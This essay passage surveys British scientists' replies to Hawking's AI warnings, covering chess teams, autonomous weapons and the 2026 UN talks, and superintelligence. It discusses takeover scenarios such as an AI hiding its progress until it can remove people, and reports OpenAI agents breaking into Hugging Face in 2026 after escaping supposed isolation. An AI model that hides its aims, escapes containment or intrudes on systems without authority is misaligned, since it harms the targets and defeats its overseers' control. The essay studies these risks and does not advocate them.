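**Mathematical insight.** The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be running those rules. Critics usually reply that the mathematician can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and it may be impossible to know that about a program complicated enough to match a mathematician.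 Bishop admits that Penrose's argument has been extensively attacked. Even if Penrose was right, the statement a machine cannot prove may be irrelevant to designing better machines.

These arguments do little to support Bishop's third step, the one about teams. Searle has the man in his room answer perfectly in order to show that perfect answers don't prove understanding. But if a machine can converse perfectly without understanding, another machine might design a perfect computer chip without understanding it, leaving a human partner with nothing to add. "Dancing with Pixies" is about what a machine feels, not what it can do. Only Penrose's argument identifies a task at which people would beat the machine.

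The fourth step is also weak. If a machine scored 1,000,000 on some scale of ability and the machine with its human partner scored 1,000,001, the team would be ahead, as Bishop predicts, but the machine could still have reached its score through an intelligence explosion. Bishop avoids this problem by defining the singularity as the point where AI exceeds people in all domains. Hawking's fear did not depend on AI being better at everything, because a machine could take over from people while remaining worse than they are at proving one kind of theorem.

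### Prescott's loyal machines

In *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, a paper he gave the year before Hawking's warnings, Prescott (2013) agreed that AI might well overtake the raw brain power of an average person, which has changed little in about 100,000 years. But people have not relied on raw brain power alone since the Stone Age. They have boosted it with written symbols, the abacus, the telephone and now computers. Prescott therefore based his argument on a comparison that required no theory of consciousness. He compared AI with all human minds working together with all their tools, which he called "enhanced collective intelligence" (ECI).

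Since AI is one of those tools, every advance in AI is also an advance for the people who have it. Prescott wrote AI+ for a machine slightly above human level and AI++ for one far above it, and reasoned that

AI+ implies ECI+, and AI++ implies ECI++.

On this view people can never fall behind, because their intelligence grows with that of their machines. This is true almost by definition, since if AI counts as part of the collective, the collective cannot be less intelligent than the AI, just as a family cannot have less money than its richest member. But the richest member may not share the money, and ECI could likewise keep rising while machines supplied nearly all of the intelligence and people had very little say in its use.

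Prescott saw part of this problem when he considered that AI might split off from people, with a malevolent machine hiding its progress until it was ready to get rid of them. He thought this scenario assumed that machines would share humanity's worst tribal instincts. He also thought that people and machines would go on needing each other, because there was little economic incentive to build machines for the things that human brains and bodies already do well. A popular version of the argument, The Conversation's *Super-intelligent machines aren’t to be feared*, gives the example of the 2013 RoboCup football tournament, where robots could pass the ball around but were far clumsier than people.

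The point about tribal instincts is a fair criticism of the *Terminator* films. The economic point is much weaker, because companies pay wages for the things people do well and so have a strong incentive to automate that work as soon as they can.

Prescott answered Hawking in an article that appeared on the World Economic Forum's website as *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*. He wrote that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people together with "whatever loyal AI-tech we are able to command". He thought that people and AI together would beat either alone.

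Prescott's argument that people and machines together would beat machines alone is a better reply to Hawking than Bishop's, because it addresses who would win rather than what a machine lacks. But it works only if the machines on people's side are loyal and nearly as capable as the hostile one. If one company's newest system is far ahead of the rest, everyone else has to fight it with older ones. And if engineers build all the leading systems by similar methods, a fault that turns one of them against people may be present in the others. Prescott did not discuss either condition, and his evidence came from chess.

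### What became of the chess teams

Prescott took the example from Clive Thompson's book *Smarter Than You Think*. Computers had already overtaken grandmasters, but according to Thompson the best players in the world were teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov had introduced this kind of chess in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. Between 2005 and 2008 there were eight large "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use computers however they liked. Two amateurs who were good with chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters.

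Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, later used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he measured how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move and how large the player's errors were. The freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but did slightly worse than the computers on the size of their errors. Even in the years when human-computer teams were most famous, their lead depended on the measure used.

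By 2017, teams of a person and a program had probably lost their advantage over programs playing alone. In a freestyle chess tournament that year called the Ultimate Challenge, a program came first and the best such team came third. One tournament proves little, but correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, suggests the same.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, insisted that people still mattered. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that he had thought of his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres himself and that computers had checked them. He found the programs weak at long-term planning in positions where the pawns are locked and little changes for many moves.

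His game against Sergey Osipov in the final shows what he meant. Edwards wanted to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board so that he could regroup his own pieces and attack. By his count, he needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square, and it had two more to go. He believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw under the rules of chess. Edwards tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw.

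Edwards (2023) was much gloomier in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, where he wrote that programs based on neural networks had made it very hard to win a game within about two years of their arrival. The fifth world champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Jouni, Williamson and Blass (2023) discussed nine wins that had appeared in the next final by 27 December 2023. One of the finalists had died earlier that month, so his opponents had presumably won by default.

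These draws don't prove that the human partner contributes nothing, because each side in correspondence chess is a person working with a program, and a game between two teams that play almost perfectly may end in a draw anyway. The nineteenth-century champion Wilhelm Steinitz believed that it should, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). But the players all have access to much the same programs, so a person who added a lot to the program's play should beat one who added little, and that now hardly ever happens.

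Chess also casts doubt on Bishop's view that the human partner's understanding would keep people ahead of machines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments for human-computer teams and in tournaments between programs. Some people were better than others at working with a program, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played ordinary chess, so understanding chess stopped being an advantage in the team tournaments.

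### Human-AI teams in other work

Chess has fixed rules and an exact score, so computers may have stopped benefiting from human partners there sooner than they will elsewhere. The broadest evidence from other tasks comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), which analysed 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reported that many people would have assumed the opposite.

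A person working with a very good AI can do worse than the AI would alone, because people don't accept all its answers and don't always know when to overrule it. Suppose the AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its human partner overrules it on ten of them. If the AI was right about six of those ten, the team loses six correct answers and gains four, so its score falls to 88.

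Teams of people and AI did best on tasks where people were already better than the AI, and on creative work such as producing text or images. This is a serious problem for Bishop and Prescott, because their argument depends on people being useful partners to a machine that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues reported an average, so some teams may still do better than either the person or the machine alone, and people may learn when to trust the machine. But an average loss is hard to reconcile with Bishop's claim that the team is *always* stronger.

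These experiments used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its AI research describe a more recent partnership, but they don't show whether the company's researchers improve the work by supervising it or mainly catch mistakes and misbehaviour. Only a comparison with the same system working alone could show whether Bishop's third step still holds, and a company would have good reason not to run that comparison on its own research.

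### Can a machine be dangerous without a mind?

Bishop also rejected Hawking's picture because he thought a robot without consciousness or understanding could not form its own goals. Any goal it seemed to have would be "the reflection of a deep rooted longing in its designer". He asked why such a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to.

The main objection is that a machine doesn't need goals in this sense to be dangerous. A chess program can beat people without longing to win. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine could harm people while pursuing a goal they had given it, because they were in its way or because it could use what they need to live. In January 2015 Stuart Russell, who had written the May article with Hawking, drafted an open letter on AI research that thousands of people signed. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns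 of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) quotes the letter's requirement that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". A machine can fail to meet that requirement even if it has no inner life.

In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop called Hawking "simultaneously wrong and right", meaning that machines would never match the whole human mind but could still threaten humanity's future. He called this danger "artificial stupidity" and gave a harmless example in his chapter. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other and pushed up the price of an out-of-print book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, until it reached $23,698,655.93. Bishop feared that armed robots facing each other across a border could escalate in the same way before anybody stepped in, and he thought this was a reason to be "very concerned".

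Shadbolt, then professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, also thought that machines could endanger everyone without having minds. He was sceptical about superintelligence, and told people who expected it soon to look inside the algorithms and see how much the algorithms were *not* doing. But Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* reports that when he asked himself whether people could build systems that are an existential threat, he answered "Of course we can". People might carelessly give such systems control over parts of their lives, and the systems might then do things that nobody expected, though not "on their own volition". A program can be very smart at its task and dumb about everything else, so Shadbolt blamed the people who would put it in charge and called the danger "natural stupidity".

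Bishop and Shadbolt therefore accepted that AI could be a grave danger but disagreed with Hawking about why. Hawking thought the danger would come when machines became more intelligent than people. Bishop and Shadbolt thought it depended on how much people let machines decide, so it could arise long before machines were very intelligent. In their view, people can act on the danger now by keeping a person in charge of decisions that matter.

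The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fit Shadbolt's description. The break-in can be explained without assuming that they were self-aware, and OpenAI wrongly thought it had isolated them. But breaking into a real company takes a great deal of skill, and OpenAI had not asked them to do it. Whether they acted of their own volition made no difference to the people who had to find and stop them. A more skilful system can do more damage when people make a mistake with it, so Shadbolt's danger also grows with the machine's ability, as Hawking's did.

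### Bryson: AI as part of human ability

In The Observer, Bryson (2015) rejected Hawking and his co-authors' comparison of AI to an alien civilisation. AI "just makes us smarter", she wrote, and she disliked hearing that it was going to take over. She did not think this made AI safe, because as people get smarter they keep creating dangers such as climate change, the extinction of species and nuclear weapons. Her concern was whether people could keep regulating themselves, and AI with them, well enough to avoid serious damage. She thought they had done "pretty well" so far, though engineers sometimes make mistakes and nobody can guarantee that they won't.

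Bryson and Prescott both saw AI as an addition to human ability. Prescott inferred that what is good for AI will be good for people, but Bryson inferred that people are responsible for what they do with it. Bryson's conclusion follows much better, because something can add to human power without being harmless, as nuclear weapons do. She had already helped write the British principles for robotics with Winfield and others, and Bryson (2023), in *Science AMA Series*, mentions that several governments were consulting her about what AI developers owe to society.

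Bryson's argument assumes that people can still understand and stop the thing they are regulating. They can inspect a nuclear warhead, and it will not redesign itself between inspections, but Hawking feared a machine that would. Regulation of the kind Bryson wanted can deal with machines that engineers can check and switch off. If they build one that they can't, the fact that it is a human product, as she says, will not help anyone control it.

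## Why did Noel Sharkey put weapons and present-day robots first?

Noel Sharkey began warning about robots more than six years before Hawking spoke to the BBC, but he feared stupid robots. Bishop and Shadbolt also worried that people would arm machines that understood little. Sharkey made preventing this his main work, and he thought it urgent because governments were already paying for such weapons.

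### From *Robot Wars* to real ones

The British public knew Sharkey as head judge of *Robot Wars*, a BBC2 programme in which home-made robots fought each other. He was also professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield and had held posts at Yale and Stanford. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Noel Sharkey*, he has focused since 2006 on the ethics and law of robots in child care, elder care, policing and war. He learned about armed robots in early 2007 and spent six months reading the US Air Force's plans.

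On 27 February 2008 Sharkey spoke about military robots at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. His university announced the speech under the headline *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008). More than 4,000 robots were then deployed in Iraq, and the United States planned to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010. A person still made every decision to use lethal force, but the Pentagon was giving priority to robots that would decide for themselves. Sharkey saw the first steps towards an international arms race, with programmes under way in Israel, South Korea, China, Russia and elsewhere.

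He also thought that terrorists might soon use robots in place of suicide bombers. He wouldn't explain how to build one, but he put the cost of a small drone with an autopilot and satellite navigation at around £250, a figure that Times Higher Education repeated the following week. Such a drone is much simpler than the weapons the Pentagon wanted, because it flies to a chosen location and doesn't have to recognise anyone. Terrorists could therefore use it without any progress in AI.

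Winfield complained that newspapers turned dull stories about robots into frightening ones. Sharkey sought such coverage, with articles called "March of the killer robots" and "Robot wars are a reality". He said he courted the press because the military was using unmanned vehicles to kill. He believed academics had a duty to alert the public to ethical problems in their own field.

According to KCRW's *Noel Sharkey*, he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts formed in 2009. He also helped to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups that began its public work in London in April 2013. Its campaign for a ban was already a year old when Hawking and his co-authors mentioned autonomous weapons in May 2014.

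### The case against autonomous weapons

Sharkey set out his case most fully in an interview that he and Kanunnikova published on the Russian International Affairs Council's website. The interview took place after the September 2019 drone attack on a Saudi oil refinery, which he mentions.

The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians, a rule lawyers call distinction. Sharkey said nobody could rely on a machine to do this, because it is "not just a visual task". Many fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge from the context. Cameras and other sensors also work much better in laboratories than in real settings with shadows, and an enemy could trick a machine into killing the wrong people.

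Even a very accurate machine could kill many civilians where they far outnumber fighters. Suppose that 10 fighters are hiding among 990 civilians, and that a machine classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will identify about ten fighters and mistake about ten civilians for fighters, so about half of the people it attacks will be civilians. A soldier with the same error rate would do just as badly, but a good score in a laboratory still isn't enough.

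Under the rule of proportionality, the law also forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), Sharkey said that "there's no software that can make a robot proportional". A sensor might count the people near a bridge, but deciding how many of their lives destroying it is worth takes judgement, and nobody has a formula for that. A commander could make that judgement before launching the weapon, but only with a fair idea of what it will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where.

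Sharkey's fellow campaigners add that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing by a machine. A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but if a machine chooses the victim, its commander can deny making the choice and its programmers can deny foreseeing it. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made the same point in November 2026, saying that objects cannot "be held accountable when things go wrong", according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

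The British government accepts that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. A witness welcomed this principle in evidence to the UK Parliament as "an excellent starting point", but it is only a starting point, because a court cannot use it to determine which person to put on trial.

Sharkey also thought it an affront to human dignity to let a machine decide who lives and who dies, even if the machine never made a mistake. This objection will not persuade people who care only about how many die. They may reply that a civilian killed by a shell is no better off if a human gunner fired it from miles away without knowing she was there.

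Sharkey worried most about international security. The major powers were all developing these weapons and planned to use them in swarms, which could start an accidental conflict at a border and fight it at great speed. No country will reveal how its combat programs work, so nobody can predict what will happen when two countries' programs meet. In Bishop's example, the interaction of pricing programs on Amazon had similarly unpredictable results for a book about flies.

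He also told Kanunnikova that swarms could easily overwhelm existing defences, as 18 drones carrying bombs had done at the Saudi refinery. The Islamic State group had already used drones a good deal, and he thought it highly likely that insurgents would use autonomous ones. In 2008 he had suggested that robots might soon be a standard terrorist weapon. More than eleven years later he was right about cheap drones, but he still described autonomous ones as a future threat.

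Better AI would affect Sharkey's arguments in different ways. If machines become much better at recognising people and understanding what those people are doing, his doubts about distinction, which were not his greatest worry, will weaken. His warning about an arms race will become stronger, because armies will want the machines more and trust them with more decisions. The argument from dignity will be unaffected.

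### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, was the best-known opponent of this view in Sharkey's own field. Arkin argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Robots don't feel the fear, anger or desire for revenge that lead soldiers to shoot civilians, and because they don't need to protect themselves, they can hold their fire until they are sure. They could also report soldiers' crimes. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any planned attack that would break the laws of war, much as Winfield's consequence engine blocked harmful moves. He didn't claim that any existing robot was good enough.

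Arkin and Sharkey debated the question at a UN meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the same month as Hawking's newspaper article. Sharkey's argument about distinction is a strong objection to Arkin's governor, because software can forbid an attack on civilians only if it can identify them. He also said there is no way to formally test such programs for the confusion of a real war. Arkin's robot might therefore pass every trial and still fail in combat.

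Arkin is right, though, that robots should be judged against human soldiers. Sharkey objected that nobody could *guarantee* that the machines would obey the law, but no army can guarantee that of its soldiers. If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same battles, it would be hard to defend a ban on the ground that they still killed some. Nobody has published such a comparison, and a fair one would be very difficult to make.

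Even if Arkin was right about this, his argument did not address Sharkey's fear of accidental war. Two robot swarms that took care not to harm civilians could still start fighting each other before either government had decided to go to war.

### The British government's position

Sharkey wanted Britain to support a treaty banning these weapons. The government refused for years, although it agreed with much of what he said about the machines. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that the rules of distinction and proportionality would be "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 (2020), a British group that campaigns on weapons, objected that this makes the rules sound like problems with a definite solution. It argued that the rules get their force from moral agents who are free to obey or break them, so a machine could not follow them in the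 required sense however well it performed.

In a policy published in June 2022, the UK government called it "not acceptable" for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A peer or MP then asked whether ministers would support a treaty prohibiting those weapons. According to the website Parallel Parliament, the government answered that it would not, because international humanitarian law already provided a robust framework. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the government said that no state should develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons, and that it had none and did not intend to develop any.

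This position is more coherent than it sounds. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters is already illegal to use in a populated area, and a total ban might also forbid useful defences. A questioner at a UK Parliament hearing gave the example of a system that only defends a ship in an obvious battle, where almost full autonomy could be lawful. Even the robotics principles that Winfield, Bryson and others drew up in 2010 included an exception for weapons in the interests of national security.

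But existing law leaves each government to decide, mostly in secret, whether its own weapons comply. Humanitarian law governs how countries fight, but it does little to stop them from racing to build weapons or starting a war by accident, which is what Sharkey feared most. "Context-appropriate" is also a weak safeguard, because it could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person chose the area and time before launching the weapon.

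### What did Sharkey say about superintelligence?

Sharkey does not appear to have answered Hawking's BBC interview directly, and Ingham and Mollard did not quote him in their survey of experts that week. But in August 2009 he had already said that the threat came from people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not from super-intelligent, "Terminator-style" robots taking over the world. He said that this danger "is here today rather than in some distant future".

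Sharkey was exaggerating slightly about "today". In the same interview he described armed robots that choose their own targets as "the next thing that is coming", and eighteen months earlier his university had said that a human was always involved in the decision to kill. Remote-controlled drones existed in 2009, but drones without an operator were still only planned.

Sharkey's reason for doubting superintelligence was close to Bishop's. He had worked in AI for 30 years and loved it, but he said the military's view of the field was "based on science fiction". He warned that recognising speech or faces was not true intelligence. World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009) describes a *New Scientist* interview from that year in which he explained that programming a robot to respond as a person would doesn't bring it closer to real intelligence.

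Hawking's warning did not visibly change Sharkey's mind. In a later article by the BBC journalist Jane Wakefield on whether people need to fear AI, he argued for rules on battlefield robots. Afflictor's *In The Long Run, There Is A Lot To Worry About* reproduces part of her article, which describes a sentry robot on the South Korean border called SGR-1. The robot had a machine gun and could identify a possible target more than two miles away by heat and motion. It needed a person's permission to fire, but that requirement could be removed without any breakthrough in AI.

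When Kanunnikova asked Sharkey, in or after late 2019, whether a "rise of the machines" was possible, he replied that he saw "no evidence to believe that this will happen" and added that "the future is still a while away". This denial is less confident than Winfield's "fantasy". It also does not address the argument about self-improvement, since Hawking was describing something that he said had not yet begun.

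### The letter that Hawking signed

Hawking and Sharkey both wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, whatever they thought of each other's predictions. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented an open letter calling for one. Hawking signed the letter, which Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had helped to organise. Russell and Tegmark were two of Hawking's three co-authors from May 2014.

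The letter, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) published with a list of signatories, stated that "Starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea". It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare or expensive materials, so once a major power builds them they will become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. Sharkey had made largely the same argument at the Royal United Services Institute.

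Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories a day after the letter's launch. The number of signatories later reached 20,171, including 2,981 researchers in those fields. Apart from Hawking, the best-known signatories working in Britain were Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the London AI company Google DeepMind, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (CSER, 2015) also lists Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Price, and Elon Musk, one of the centre's advisers.

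Several of these people are better known for worrying about superintelligence than about drones, so it is hard to describe the British dispute as one between those who feared future machines and those who cared about present ones. Hassabis was trying to build human-level AI, but he could agree with Sharkey that nobody should let it choose whom to kill.

The signatories wanted to ban only *offensive* autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which would have allowed autonomous weapons that defend a ship. The weapons they wanted to ban are similar to those the British government says no state should build. The signatories and the government differed mainly over whether to put the ban in a treaty.

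### Jobs, care homes and police drones

In December 2015 Sharkey, by then an emeritus professor, helped launch another organisation, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, at the Wellcome Trust in London. He used the occasion to attack British policy on robots in general. BuzzFeed News' *Rise Of Robots Means UK Is "Sleepwalking" Into Danger* (2015) reports that he called the policy "pathetic". He said the government had put £17 million into robotics research, but its documents did not discuss the effects on society and mentioned ethics once, low down in one of them.

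His complaints at the launch covered a wide range of machines:

- **Jobs.** Robots were threatening millions of British jobs and already putting farm labourers out of work. Andy Haldane of the Bank of England had estimated that robots and other technologies could replace 15 million.
- **Care.** Robots that look after old people carry cameras that film them in their own rooms.
- **Policing.** One American state allowed the police to arm drones with non-lethal weapons. A South African firm had sold a mining company 25 drones with pepper spray and rubber bullets, for use against striking miners.
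- **Terrorism.** Somebody could load 50 driverless cars with explosives and program in a target.

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, added that people cannot help treating lifelike robots as alive. In some experiments, people had lied to others to protect a robot.

Sharkey compared this with the internet. He said its users in the 1980s would have laughed at anyone who predicted online shopping and child pornography, and that by the time policymakers paid attention it was too late. The comparison is a good argument for thinking early about a technology, but it also counts against his confidence about which problems to consider. If experts on the early internet could not foresee what it would become, robotics experts in 2015 might not have foreseen the AI of 2026 either.

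Some of Sharkey's examples had little to do with AI. A person can fly a pepper-spray drone by remote control, and a camera in a bedroom invades privacy whether or not it is attached to a robot. He was objecting to what employers, police forces and care homes might do with machines, so it hardly mattered to his argument how intelligent the machines were. He also had to weigh benefits he had once praised. In 2009 he named harvesting crops among the jobs he was happy to give to robots.

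In its coverage of the launch, BuzzFeed News reported a forecast from the International Federation of Robotics of 31 million service robots by 2018, up from fewer than 200,000 in 2015. Companies had already sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by 2015, so the two figures can't cover the same types of robot. The number of robots was certainly growing, but not by the 150-fold in three years that these figures imply.

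### The weapons talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to ban any. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft possible elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", so it might or might not be binding. UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain joined that consensus.

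On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules, while five voted against and nine abstained. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* lists the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

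The vote shows that many governments now share Sharkey's concern, but Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and two of the countries with the most advanced military AI were among the five. In Geneva, countries decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty that more than 160 want.

The convention's five-yearly review conference began on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and four other countries proposed opening negotiations.

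The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that nations at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Tegmark, still campaigning eleven years after the open letter, complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

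Activists say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not on a large scale. These reports are difficult to check because armies rarely say how much a person was involved in a particular attack. If the reports are right, Sharkey's "next thing that is coming" arrived about a decade later than he implied in 2009, but still before any treaty.

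Britain's position has moved a little. After the conference, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an instrument. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* notes that participating countries must recommend the instrument's legal form and will consider a binding protocol, which Britain had previously thought unnecessary. This is only weak evidence of a larger shift, since Russia and the United States also let the decision through. Pollard also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to British troops and help them operate where an enemy tries to keep them out.

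A month earlier, a Conservative MP had asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution, NATO discussions and "practical risk-reduction measures", but no treaty. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* had already criticised Britain for relying on a forum deadlocked by its own rules while refusing to support a mandate for a new protocol there. The November decision partly addresses the complaint about the mandate but does not end the deadlock.

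Sharkey does not appear to have commented publicly on the conference. In his earlier interview with Kanunnikova, he made a military argument for caution. He said it would be "a grave error of judgement" to rush AI into military use before anyone understood its faults, because armies that did so might lose to opponents with older, more reliable weapons. British ministers have not taken that advice. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe advanced military AI as a priority for the country and write that its new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

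## What did Murray Shanahan and others who took the long-term risk seriously claim?

Murray Shanahan told the BBC on 2 December 2014 that the public saw machines overtaking people as a substantial worry, but AI researchers did not. He thought the right view was probably between the two. He said there was no need for panic, but researchers should start thinking about the issue. He was asking for some attention to a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas Sharkey wanted people to look at weapons that governments were already paying for.

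Imperial College London listed Shanahan among the many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. He was less pessimistic than Hawking, but by his own account he was more worried than most people in his field, which the notice did not make clear. "Concerned but not alarmed" would have been a better label. The notice's headline also described his views as a reply to Hawking, although the two men agreed about what to do. In January 2015 both were advisers to the same Cambridge research centre, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Shanahan had also helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of one of his seminars.

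### Copying a brain

Shanahan set out his reasons in a short book, *The Technological Singularity*, which MIT Press published in 2015. He explained in Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book* that he had started it a couple of years earlier, when only a few people even in AI knew the basic arguments. Penguin Random House, which distributes the book, says he aimed to investigate scenarios, not make predictions.

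Winfield's energy estimate had counted only against evolving an AI. Shanahan concentrated on two other routes, engineering one from scratch and copying a brain, which researchers call whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan every neuron and connection in a brain and then run a simulation of it on a computer. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the argument roughly like this:

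1. Physical processes in the brain determine everything people do and say.
2. A neuron takes in impulses and sends out others, so an electronic part that did the same could stand in for it.
3. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 80 billion. Existing computers could simulate the mouse's, if somebody mapped them.
4. Engineers could then enlarge the mouse brain and add parts for language and other human abilities.

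The first two steps are fairly modest, and they seem to answer Winfield's best objection, that nobody has a theory of general intelligence, because someone copying a brain doesn't need one. But the fourth step brings the problem back. An engineer who wants to add language to a mouse brain has to know how language works, which is harder than multiplying the neurons by 1,100. Perkowitz notes that Shanahan recognised he was relying on breakthroughs he could not specify.

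The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that even the copying was much further off than enthusiasts believed. Biologists had known the full wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, and they still could not simulate the worm properly. The worm is a strong objection to the third step, because it shows that researchers need to know what each connection does as well as how the neurons are wired. Shanahan had reason to take Brooks seriously, since Brooks's criticisms had helped turn him away from logic-based AI in the early 1990s.

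Brooks also objected that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after a month of classes, so programs were nowhere near improving themselves. That objection no longer holds, given how much of its AI research Anthropic now says Claude leads. But Claude is a language model and was not built by copying a brain, so progress since 2015 supports Shanahan's general claim that human-level AI is possible more than it supports the route he described in most detail.

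### From human level to superintelligence

Shanahan thought human-level machines would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligent ones. He pointed out that a simulated brain would not eat or sleep, that its signals would take nanoseconds instead of milliseconds, and that it could copy itself.

These advantages differ greatly in size. Someone who works 40 hours a week could do about four times as much by working all 168. A brain with signals a million times faster could in principle do a year of thinking in about half a minute, although a real simulation would be much slower, because a computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron. Copying has no obvious limit except the cost of the computers.

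Shanahan's argument doesn't require a machine to understand itself or improve its own design, so it avoids Winfield's second and third "ifs". This is its great strength. But it leads first to a huge number of very fast minds of ordinary ability. A thousand average chess players with a year to think about each move might still lose to a grandmaster. To reach superintelligence, the fast minds would have to succeed at AI research, which again raises Winfield's question of whether each gain is harder than the last.

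Shanahan also saw this as a reason for hope. Wyatt's review of *The Technological Singularity* (2020) quotes him arguing that science is the best hope against climate change, poverty and disease, and that the best way to speed up science is to "recruit, train, and apply more brilliant minds".

### Why a machine might not think like a person

The other route was to engineer an AI from first principles, which Shanahan expected to produce something much harder to understand than a copied brain. In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Shanahan (2012) discussed Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it. Wittgenstein meant that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture. A lion at least lives on the same planet as people and has a body that gets hungry, whereas an AI designed by another AI would share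 even less with them.

Shanahan (2015) took the idea further in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge. Healthy people have a sense of purpose, are aware of the world and of themselves, and can suffer and feel for others. Shanahan argued that a machine might have some of these traits without the others. A human-level AI would have to be aware of the world, because it would need language, and people use language mainly to talk about the world they share. But he saw no obvious reason why it would have to feel anything, and thought it might do all the intellectual work that people do "coldly and without feeling".

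Mark Bishop also thought that machines would feel nothing, but he took this as a reason not to fear that they would subjugate anyone. Shanahan thought a machine could pursue goals without feeling, and the lack of feeling was part of what worried him. Empathy helps stop people from hurting each other for gain, and a machine without it would have only the restraints its makers gave it.

### The trouble with rewards

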